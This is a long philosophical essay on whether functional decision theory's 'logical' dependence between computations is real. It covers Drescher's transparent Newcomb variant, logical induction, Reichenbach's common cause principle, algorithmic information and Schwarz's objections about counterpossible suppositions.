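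However, this reply doesn't show that the twin's act depends on hers. A third party with a faster computer could run the program before either twin has finished. Learning the output changes nothing about the twins, but he then finds no correlation between their acts, for the same reason that someone who knows the product finds none between the displays.

Ordinary causal dependence remains even when someone knows all the facts. Someone who knows that a switch is up and a lamp is on gives both facts probability 1, so the two are uncorrelated for that person, but the lamp still depends on the switch. If logical dependence is a relation in the world, it should also remain under full knowledge. The Mars and Venus argument can't show that it does, because it starts from a correlation that full knowledge removes.

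Wei Dai, whose question prompted the post, raised a case in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* where this affects a decision. Two agents with similar but not identical decision procedures play a prisoner's dilemma in turn. The second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly. Dai argued that computing his move removes her uncertainty about it, and with it the correlation, so she should defect. The first player can foresee this and defects as well. Dai suggested that the second player might do better if she did not try to make her mathematical reasoning as accurate as possible, and he counted the case among his unsolved problems.

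In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that a central intuition behind his theory is that more computing power or knowledge should not harm a rational agent. In Dai's game, the extra knowledge or computing power does harm the second player if the link between the players is just a correlation in her beliefs. To avoid this result, a defender of logical dependence has to say that the link remains after she finishes her simulation, and explain what the link is without appealing to her uncertainty.

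The logical node is therefore a useful and perhaps unavoidable way for a deliberating agent to model her own situation. We cannot tell from the calculator example or the limits of self-prediction whether the node also represents something on which both acts depend.

### Arrows between mathematical facts

Even as a modelling device, the node is hard to connect to other mathematical facts. Yudkowsky admits that Bayesian networks, the family of probabilistic graphs that includes causal graphs, are poorly suited to representing mathematical implication. An arrow in a causal graph has a direction, whereas "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A".

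For example, 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 7336 − 1048 = 6288 imply each other. Giving each fact its own node with an arrow to the other would create a loop, which causal graphs don't allow. Drawing only one arrow would make one fact control the other, and there is no arithmetical reason to choose either direction. In the discussion with Dai, Yudkowsky said he represents two-way implications like this with a single node.

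That doesn't help when an implication runs only one way. If the product of two numbers ends in 8, it is even, but an even product need not end in 8. Setting "ends in 8" to true should make "even" true, and setting "even" to false should make "ends in 8" false. An arrow from "ends in 8" to "even" handles only the first intervention, because intervening on a variable changes nothing upstream of it.

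*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several kinds of computation that Yudkowsky did not yet know how to put in a causal graph, including those that depend on other computations and those that reason about others without simulating them. He told Dai that he had no good formal theory of logical uncertainty and had only drawn "a boundary rope around a few simple logical inferences" and added them to causal graphs.

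### Drescher's problem

In 2010 Drescher found a case where it matters which facts the node controls. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered, roughly, that a computation depends on the agent's decision if, given what one already knows, supposing an output for the decision lets one infer something new about the computation's output.

Drescher's case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor runs an infallible simulation to determine whether she will take only the large box if she sees a million dollars in it. The predictor also picks a digit of π too far along for her to compute, and checks whether it is zero. The million goes into the large box if either she would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. She knows all this, and she sees the million.

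To follow the inference, suppose that before looking she gives 0.5 to each choice and 0.1 to the digit's being zero.

| Her decision on seeing the million | Digit of π | Large box | Probability before she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | not zero | full | 0.45 |
| take only the large box | zero | empty | 0.05 |
| take both boxes | not zero | empty | 0.45 |
| take both boxes | zero | full | 0.05 |

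Before she looks, her decision and the digit are independent. Once she sees the million, only the first and last rows remain. She can then infer that the digit is not zero if she supposes that she takes only the large box, and that it is zero if she supposes that she takes both. By the test Yudkowsky had given, the digit of π depends on her decision. If she wanted the digit to be zero badly enough, say because of a large bet, then under the theory she should take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher pointed out that this is the wrong decision, since she has no choice about the digit.

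This correlation arises in the same way as the one between the two coins. The contents of the box are a common effect of her simulated decision and the digit, and she has seen what the box contains. In a graph with arrows from the decision and the digit to the box, intervening on the decision changes the box but not the digit, which is the desired result. But drawing the graph that way is hard to justify, because "exactly one of the two is true" is itself a mathematical fact about the outputs of two computations, and any two of the three facts imply the third.

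Yudkowsky considered two solutions. One was to construct a complete graph of mathematics, showing which facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge gained by observing something physical, such as the box, differently from knowledge gained by reasoning. The box would then be a physical descendant of both computations, and if we supposed a different decision, that would change the box but not the digit.

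Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold up. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, the user learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. And if the predictor derives mathematically, from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, that the box will be full, and explains this to the agent while her eyes are closed, she has the same information about the two computations as she would get by looking in the box. He also asked what the arrows in a complete graph of mathematics would stand for, if not inference, and what would keep them from forming loops.

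Yudkowsky conceded that his proposed rule looked a little ad hoc, and that the decision's output is as constant as the digit of π, so supposing that either were different makes the model equally inconsistent. That considerably weakens the case for the node. Almost everyone agrees that in this problem the agent's decision should vary and the digit should stay fixed, but neither the correlations nor the implications between them explain why.

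### Probabilities for facts nobody has computed

Part of the difficulty in 2009 was that nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Dai complained that he didn't even know how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement such as P = NP, an open problem in computer science, let alone represent the correlation between two agents who were not identical.

The standard axioms of probability don't help, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. Yet nothing random determines the digit, and mathematicians haven't even proved that π is normal in base 10, meaning that all strings of digits of the same length appear equally often in the long run.

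Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.10 represents a probability of 0.1. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences, the market sets prices, and traders buy and sell. The traders are computer programs with limited time to compute their trades. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

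Suppose the market regularly priced the claim that a distant digit of π is 7 at $0.05. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who bought a share for each digit would gain about $0.05 per share on average. If the price were $0.20, she could profit by selling. If no program fast enough to trade can distinguish the digits from random ones, the only price she can't exploit in the long run is about $0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist by giving an algorithm that finds them. The algorithm combines the strategies of more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combined strategy can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

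The same mechanism produces correlations between machines. Suppose "the program on Mars outputs 7" trades at $0.50 and "the program on Venus outputs 7" trades at $0.70. A trader who knows that the programs are identical can buy the first, sell the second and keep $0.20 whatever the output is. Over a long series of such cases, these trades push the two prices together, even if nobody has run either program. The guarantees concern the long run, so they do not determine the right probability for a single product like 123 × 456. But they show that a reasoner can have well-behaved probabilities for facts she hasn't computed, and that she can have good reason to treat the outputs of two copies of a program as correlated.

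Logical induction doesn't determine the arrows in a graph. The prices of "A", "B" and "A and B" are enough to calculate the probabilities of A given B and of B given A, but not to tell whether A depends on B, B depends on A, or both depend on something else. The probabilities in the Mars and Venus example fit at least three graphs, which imply different results if somebody forces the Mars display to show 56,086.

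| Graph | Probability that Venus shows 56,088 after do(Mars = 56,086) |
|---|---|
| product → Mars, product → Venus | 0.5 |
| Mars → Venus | 0.0198 |
| Venus → Mars | 0.5 |

For physical displays, we can rule out the middle graph by tampering with the calculator on Mars and checking that nothing changes on Venus. This test doesn't work for mathematical facts, because nobody can change a digit of π to see which other facts would change with it.

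Better probabilities would not solve Drescher's problem either. After the agent sees the million, a good logical inductor should treat her decision and the digit of π as almost perfectly correlated, because given what she knows, either one determines the other. It should treat her decision and the predictor's simulation of it the same way. Functional decision theory requires the simulation to vary with her decision while the digit stays fixed, but the correlations don't distinguish the two cases.

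## Agreement between machines with no common origin

The matching machines in the examples so far share a history, such as a master copy or a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this makes subjunctive dependence look like the effect of a common cause, because any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same events. They imagine finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe, both doing the same calculation. We might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. The machines may differ in design, and nobody copied one from the other, but both display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain the match, and that the relationship need not be causal.

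The example shows that machines can agree without copying, but copying may still matter when it has happened. Two students can give the same answer because one copied from the other or because each worked it out. Similarly, a causal theorist can give one explanation for why calculators from a single factory agree and another for why the alien pair does.

If a "working" calculator is defined as one that adds correctly, two working calculators must show the same sum, and the remaining question is why both civilisations have such machines. On Earth, copying explains why two machines both add, but not why a machine that adds shows 7336 rather than some other number. Functional decision theorists can therefore say that arithmetic has the same role in both cases, and that copying is only one way two machines can come to compute the same function.

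### One function by two methods

The two machines don't need to follow the same steps to agree. Suppose one machine adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 term by term and gets 5,050. Another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. It multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and halves the result, which also gives 5,050.

A physical description of each machine would explain its own display, and the two descriptions together would imply that the displays match for n = 100. They would not show that the machines also agree for other values of n, but a short proof does. Both machines show 1 when n = 1. If they agree for some n, the first machine gets its next total by adding n + 1, and

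n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the second machine's answer for n + 1. They therefore agree for every n, as long as they work properly and have enough memory. The proof doesn't mention who built the machines.

Machines with no common origin are much less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a correct one. If the first machine stops one term early, it shows 4950, but the second can't make this mistake because it doesn't add a sequence of terms. Suppose two independently designed machines each make an error on one sum in a hundred, and each error is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 wrong numbers. The probability that both show the same wrong number on a given sum is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in ten million. Copies with a shared bug, such as the dropped carry, agree on wrong answers far more often. If distant machines repeatedly make the same mistakes, that is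 therefore good evidence of a shared origin, and much stronger evidence than matching correct answers.

### Looking for a physical common cause

A causal theorist might still look for a common cause further back, in the early universe. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Reichenbach, few systems have been completely isolated throughout their past, except regions too far apart for any influence to have reached both. The two civilisations may therefore share some history. But the early universe is a common cause only of the calculators' existence, not of their agreement. Changing it might prevent one civilisation from existing or lead the other to build different machines, but it would not change both displays in step, as changing a master copy would.

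Shared laws of nature do not fit Reichenbach's definition of a common cause, although they seem more promising because both machines rely on matter behaving in the same way. His common cause is an event that comes before its effects, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its probability must be strictly between 0 and 1. A law does not happen at a particular time, and if we use the laws to calculate chances, they have probability 1. The laws also do not favour 7336, because they apply equally to a faulty calculator that shows 7337.

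Selection for correct arithmetic explains more. Merchants who use bad calculators lose money, so people stop making bad calculators, and aliens presumably have similar reasons. But these are two separate processes, so they are similar causes, not a common cause. To explain why both processes favour the same answer, we also need the fact that 6288 objects and another 1048 objects make 7336 objects in both places. A causal theorist may call this a physical regularity and a functional decision theorist may call it an arithmetical fact, but under either description it is not an event in a shared past.

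The arithmetical fact has probability 1, so it also fails the requirement on probability. The logical node can therefore meet Reichenbach's conditions only if the probabilities represent the beliefs of someone who hasn't worked out the sum.

### Exceptions to Reichenbach's principle

If the alien calculators are correlated without a common cause, they are a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Philosophers have proposed several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which a 2 kg brick falls on a hard surface and breaks in two. One piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg, so if each of these events has probability r, both happen with probability r, not r². No earlier event screens them off from each other, because nothing beforehand determines where the brick will break.

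Nancy Cartwright describes a factory whose process produces a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. The chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, but would do so with probability 0.64 if they were independent. Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a good objection if Reichenbach's principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is a conceptual truth about causes.

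Other exceptions come from laws that connect things at a single moment. In electromagnetism, the electric flux through a closed surface always matches the total charge inside it. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this would hold even at the first moment of the universe, if there was one, when nothing earlier could have been a common cause.

Elliott Sober's counterexample involves two quantities that both rise over time, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain. San Pedro (2010) reproduces Sober's figures in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*.

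| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

The two quantities are above their averages in the same half of the years, so both are above average 1/2 of the time, rather than the 1/4 expected if they were independent. Sober thinks that each rises for its own reasons and that a common cause is implausible.

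Kevin Hoover replies that the figures show an association in a sample, which is not necessarily a correlation between probabilities. Each year's sea level depends on the last, so the years are not independent samples. Daniel Steel accepts the correlation as genuine, because mixing data from different periods can make unrelated quantities dependent, and he concludes that Sober has found a real counterexample. Another response, in the older encyclopedia entry, is to apply the principle to the chances of moving from one value to the next. Once we know earlier bread prices, knowing the sea level doesn't help us predict later prices.

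San Pedro points out that whether the year is later than average does screen off the two quantities. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that one can always enlarge a probability model to include events that meet Reichenbach's conditions for any finite set of correlations. Such an event is hard to interpret as a cause, and San Pedro admits he cannot see how a late year causes anything. He suggests that Sober's correlation is purely formal, meaning it arises only from how we model the data, and may not need a causal explanation.

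As in Sober's example, each alien calculator's display has its own separate causes, but the calculators are not an exception to Reichenbach's principle. Suppose there are many pairs of distant machines, and each machine receives a separately chosen number n from 1 to 100 and displays the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The two displays in a pair are independent, even though the machines compute the same function. About one pair in a hundred happens to receive the same n, and in those pairs the displays always match. An observer who looks only at those pairs creates the correlation by selecting them, as happens with the two coins once someone sees the light on. If the observer looks only at pairs in which both machines received one particular n, both displays are certain and there is no correlation.

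This leaves the regularity that the outputs match whenever the inputs do. Reichenbach's principle is about correlated events, so it doesn't require a common cause for this regularity. Someone who knows that the inputs match but hasn't worked out the sum will still treat the displays as correlated, like the observer of the calculators on Mars and Venus, but this correlation is in her personal probabilities, and the encyclopedia states the principle for objective ones. The alien calculators therefore don't refute Reichenbach, but they show that two machines can reliably agree without any cause that explains the agreement.

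### Inferring copying from a single match

People often infer copying from a single match, as a teacher does with two identical essays, without knowing how often such matches occur. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed a theory of such inferences that replaces probability with the length of descriptions.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

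The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

This is true up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. If x and y are identical, describing both takes hardly more bits than describing one, so I(x : y) is about K(x).

The algorithmic Markov condition is the causal Markov condition with this measure in place of probability. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, a string shares no further information with strings that it does not influence. So if two strings share significantly more than zero information, one has influenced the other or something has influenced both. The condition does not always show which, because, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains, it can narrow the possibilities only to a class of graphs that imply the same independences.

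Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input, and if the extra inputs share no information with one another. Pearl and Verma proved the probabilistic version in much the same way.

### Digits of π and random bits

Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who are each told to write down 1,000 binary digits, and who both write the same string. The match suggests that they agreed on the string beforehand, but if it is the beginning of π, it is easy to believe that they chose it independently. The length of a match is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a causal explanation.

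The contrast is larger with a million digits. The figures for π and the program below are rough because they depend on the computer and the programming language.

| Two identical files contain | Length of each file | Information they share |
|---|---|---|
| the first million binary digits of π | 1,000,000 bits | a few thousand bits at most |
| a million random bits | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
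| a long program full of arbitrary choices | 8,000,000 bits | perhaps 2,000,000 bits |

Even a few thousand shared bits would be too many for chance if people were equally likely to think of any short program. But Janzing and Schölkopf hold that we should judge shared information relative to background knowledge. For example, the genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. Only shared information beyond a description of the human genome suggests a closer relationship. Similarly, if both civilisations know about circles, a few dozen bits are enough to specify the first million binary digits of π. The random bits have no such short description, so if two distant planets have the same million random bits, we should infer a causal connection.

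In practice, the investigator has to recognise the digits of π, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and the digits pass many simple statistical tests for randomness. Someone who didn't know where the digits came from would wrongly infer copying. An investigator can also miss a connection, because a text and its encrypted version can share a lot of information that no efficient test reveals without the key.

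### The program and its output

If the same one-megabyte program were found on two planets, it would have the same routines in the same order and the same odd variable names. Selection for correct results wouldn't produce this match, because many other programs would give equally good results. Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link wherever two things follow the same complex rule. Their example is two machines that emit the same string because one engineer designed both.

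If we see only that each program outputs 5050, we have little reason to infer copying, because the match contains only a few bits. Unrelated programs could output the same number, as the two methods of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 do. Copying explains why machines run the same program, but not why that program outputs 5050.

The algorithmic Markov condition also gives a different result from Yudkowsky's argument about Mars and Venus. Given the program and its input, the very short instruction "run this program on this input" is enough to produce the output. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the two outputs share no further information once the shared program and input are given, even if nobody has run the program. The condition holds without a logical node because it measures information as if the reasoner had unlimited time. Under a measure that limited running time, the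 program and input might not provide a short description of a long output, and knowing one output would then shorten the description of the other.

The alien example extends only partly from calculators to agents. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species might independently develop the same normative decision theory. That is plausible if the theory can be stated briefly or if selection strongly favours it. The two species are much less likely to independently produce identical minds, which would have to match in millions of bits of arbitrary detail. Agents with no common origin are more likely to share a general method than an entire program, and they may apply that method to different beliefs and goals.

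### Mathematical explanation without causes

Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that mathematics explains the agreement belongs to a wider debate about whether mathematical facts can explain physical events without causing them. In 2013, Marc Lange argued that they can, using the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She would fail however she handed them out, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange holds that such explanations show the result to be necessary in a stronger sense than the laws of nature could make it.

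On this view, the proof about the sum from 1 to n explains why the two methods agree, wherever the machines came from. But Lange's explanation works by showing that there was no alternative. It leaves open what the displays would have shown if the sum had been different. An agent using functional decision theory has to answer that kind of question when she supposes different outputs for her decision function.

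Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley argued in 2017 that mathematics can make a difference to physical facts. They discuss North American cicadas with a 13-year life cycle. According to one biological explanation, a prime-numbered cycle helps the insects avoid predators with shorter cycles. Baron and his co-authors maintain that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, the cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. They represent the change with structural equations, like those in a causal graph, without treating the number's factors as a cause. If they are right, the displays can depend on the value of a function in the way functional decision theory requires. However, this dependence is only as clear as the conditional about 13, whose "if" part could not be true.

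Jenann Ismael and Jonathan Schaffer propose that a "common ground" best explains the connected states of entangled particles, with the separate particles being reflections of it. This is another model of a shared basis that is not a common cause. But it gives only limited support to a mathematical common ground, because entangled particles have a joint physical state and the alien calculators don't.

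A causal theorist can reject all of this and say that mathematics only describes physical facts. The strawberries, the cicadas and each calculator then have their own physical explanations, and arithmetic is a convenient way to state what those explanations have in common. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether logical objects exist, and say that referring to a function that several agents implement simplifies the exposition. They add that they could equally say the agents depend on each other. But the alien calculators have no physical influence on each other, so saying that they depend on each other still requires a non-causal account of dependence.

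## Supposing that a function had a different output

An agent using functional decision theory compares what would happen if her decision function gave one output with what would happen if it gave another. The function has only one output on a given input, so all but one of her suppositions are mathematically false. The theory has an exact formula for this comparison, but using it requires already having a graph that shows what would change with the output.

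### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in nearly the same way. The action each theory recommends is

CDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here argmaxₐ gives the action a that maximizes the quantity after it. E is an expected value, V is how good the outcome is for the agent, and x is what she has observed. P is her probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world, and G is the graph of arrows between those variables. Act is her physical action. Inside the do, FDT(P, G, x) is the logical node for the output of FDT's own procedure on inputs P, G and x.

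Her model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless because the agent can have a variable for her procedure's output without knowing its value, and because a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

CDT and FDT also handle observations differently. A CDT agent who observes x updates her probabilities on it. For an FDT agent, the observation instead determines which node she intervenes on, namely the one for her procedure's output on that input. This difference doesn't matter in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction.

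Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a more general operator, one that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. One could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both are unproved claims about prime numbers. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they require somebody to supply G, including its logical arrows, and they reuse the do operator from causal modelling.

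### Newcomb's problem under both formulas

In the CDT agent's graph, arrows run from her earlier predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. The box is not downstream of her act, so the probability p that it is full is the same for both options:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is.

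The FDT agent's graph has the logical node where the predisposition was, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" makes the box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it full with probability 0.01:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT's figures are the same, although the paper gives $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing, which is inconsistent with the paper's own probabilities. If the predictor's accuracy is r instead of 0.99, FDT recommends taking one box whenever r is above 0.5005, the threshold Lewis found for his replica.

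An agent who follows this calculation becomes almost certain that she will take one box, and 99% certain that the box is full. When she considers taking both, she sets the node to "two boxes", recomputes everything downstream of it, and gets a probability of 0.01 that the box is full. Her 99% certainty therefore gives her no reason to take both. A causal theorist will object that she is ignoring what she believes about the box. She answers that holding this belief fixed would ignore what they both believe about the predictor.

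The formula doesn't determine the answer, which depends on whether G has an arrow from the node to the prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this draws no arrow to the prediction, so she takes both boxes too.

### A supposition that could not be true

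If a decision function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. A conditional that starts "If the function had output two boxes" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not be true.

Only one of the two hypotheticals in Newcomb's problem is impossible. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else in a causal model, a property statisticians call consistency. An agent whose function outputs "one box" therefore describes the actual world when she supposes that output. But she can't tell that one-boxing is better without also evaluating the impossible output, "two boxes". She could avoid the impossibility by supposing that she runs a different program, since it is contingent which program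 she runs, but Yudkowsky and Soares's formula keeps the function fixed and varies its output.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theorists face the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, so evaluating any other action means describing a world where a deterministic part does something it doesn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the idea that an agent controls her function's output applies equally to the idea that a deterministic agent controls her act. They also compare causal decision theory's hypotheticals to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

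The two impossibilities differ in kind, though. A cosmic ray could cause a fault that makes a calculator display 3159. For a deterministic agent to act differently, either the past would have to be different or a law of nature would have to fail somewhere, but neither would contradict arithmetic, as a different output from the same function on the same input would. Physicists and statisticians also have long experience with the first kind of supposition and a well-developed theory of it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

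### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares say very little about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes that a function had a different output. He added that, as far as he knew, there were no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

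Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a claim by contradiction. For example, if there were a largest prime, one could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and any prime factor of the result would be larger than the largest prime. In such proofs, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. Schwarz points out that if FDT's suppositions work like this, the theory fails, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

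In Newcomb's problem, supposing that the function had a different output leads to a contradiction in a few steps. The output 1 means "one box" and 2 means "two boxes", and the function in fact outputs 1. If we suppose that it outputs 2, then 1 = 2, because it has only one output. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. So if the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty and also contains a million dollars, and we can derive any number as the expected value of two-boxing.

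This can lead an agent that reasons by proof into a bad choice. The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls the problem "spurious counterfactuals". For example, a program might have to take either $5 or $10 and become certain, before acting, that it will take the $5. If it treats a conditional as true whenever the "if" part is false, it can then conclude that something terrible will happen if it takes the $10. It takes the $5 to avoid the disaster, which makes its original belief correct.

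Schwarz's next objection is that supposing a different output makes a person's probabilities inconsistent. A person who supposes that her function has a different output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could hardly calculate anything. But the axioms and the function's definition together imply its actual output. If the actual output is "one box" and she supposes it is "two boxes", she has to give both probability 1, the first because it follows from things she is certain of and the second because she is supposing it. The probabilities of two incompatible outputs can't add up to more than 1. If she gives the actual output probability 0 instead, she is certain of some premises and rejects what they imply, which also breaks the rules of probability.

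James Joyce proved a representation theorem in 1999 showing that an agent whose preferences and beliefs obey certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that the theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something. It also assumes that when she supposes an act, she supposes that it takes place. In some blackmail problems, an FDT agent who supposes that her function outputs "refuse" concludes that nobody would have blackmailed her, so she would have had nothing to refuse.

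The formula already contains a partial answer to both objections. The do operator follows only the arrows in G, which in the Newcomb graph lead to the act, the prediction, the box and the payoff. It doesn't derive everything that follows from a supposition. Nothing in the model connects the node to arithmetic, so the model treats the output much like a coin toss, and the probabilities after the intervention are ordinary. However, the model avoids the contradiction by leaving out the facts that would produce it. If the agent adds her source code and the rules for running it, those facts fix the node's value, and she has to decide which of them to give up when she supposes another value.

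### What stays fixed

Schwarz's remaining objection is that we have no good account of what it means to suppose general propositions, even possible ones. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but the hypothesis that a function gives a certain output for a certain input isn't about any time or place.

Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. We then have to decide what 6288 + 1049 would be. If it is 7338, because adding one more always makes the total one larger, the change spreads to every other sum. If it is still 7337, two different numbers added to 6288 give the same total.

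Schwarz raises the same question about decisions. If an agent supposes that FDT has a different output for one decision problem, she needs to know whether she may hold its output for another problem fixed. Suppose her function would choose tea over coffee and would also turn down a good job offer. If supposing that it chooses coffee changes the function so that it also accepts the job, she should order coffee to get the job. That is clearly the wrong reason to order coffee, but the idea of a different output doesn't rule it out. A graph with a separate node for each input rules it out, because an intervention on one node doesn't change the others. But whoever draws the graph this way is just assuming that the outputs are independent, even though one piece of code produces them all.

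The steps inside a single computation raise the same difficulty. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure, stops it just before the end, after it has compared $990,000 with $11,000, and predicts her act from that comparison. In a graph that shows each step, the comparison is upstream of the final output. Setting the final output to "two boxes" therefore changes her act but not the prediction, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the graph has a single node for the whole procedure, FDT recommends taking one. The predictor is equally accurate under either description. FDT's recommendation depends on how finely the graph divides the computation, and FDT has no rule for how finely to divide it.

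### If every counterpossible is true

Schwarz worries that too much would follow from a false supposition. This happens in the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. In that theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and so none where A is true and B is false. The conditional is then trivially true, whatever B is.

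*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. On the standard theory, both are true. According to Huang and Wen, Timothy Williamson defends this result because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. A defender can add that the sentence about the children sounds false because nobody would have a reason to assert it.

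If Williamson is right, FDT can't use the truth of such conditionals to rank actions. In a simplified version of the formula, the probability of a state on a supposition is the probability that the state would hold if the supposition were true. Suppose an agent is certain that her function outputs "one box". One-boxing is then worth $990,000, as before. But "if it had output two boxes, the box would be empty" and "if it had output two boxes, the box would be full" are both trivially true, so each gets probability 1, and two-boxing is worth

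1 × $1,000 + 1 × $1,001,000 = $1,002,000.

Taking both boxes therefore has the higher value under the formula. If her function outputs "two boxes" instead, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing is worth 1 × $1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $1,000,000. In both cases, the option her function does not output has the higher value.

Functional decision theorists can reply that their theory isn't about English conditionals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which help her evaluate actions and don't have to describe possible worlds. An agent could follow a rule for making such notes even if every counterpossible were trivially true. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents do better than CDT agents because their hypotheticals track real dependence relations. For that argument to work, some fact beyond the usefulness of the rule must make "the box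 would be empty" correct and "the box would be full" incorrect.

### How mathematicians reason about falsehoods

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs only a small part of this ability, enough to work out how a prediction about her would change if her procedure had a different output. People often manage something similar when they notice that someone is predicting them.

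The example shows that people can reason about a mathematical falsehood without concluding everything from it. But nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is false, so a mathematician who explores its negation is supposing something that may be true for all she knows. A comment under *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is reasonable to believe, given that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stronger claim. Mathematicians' reasoning about open conjectures is like the first sentence, while FDT needs conditionals like the second.

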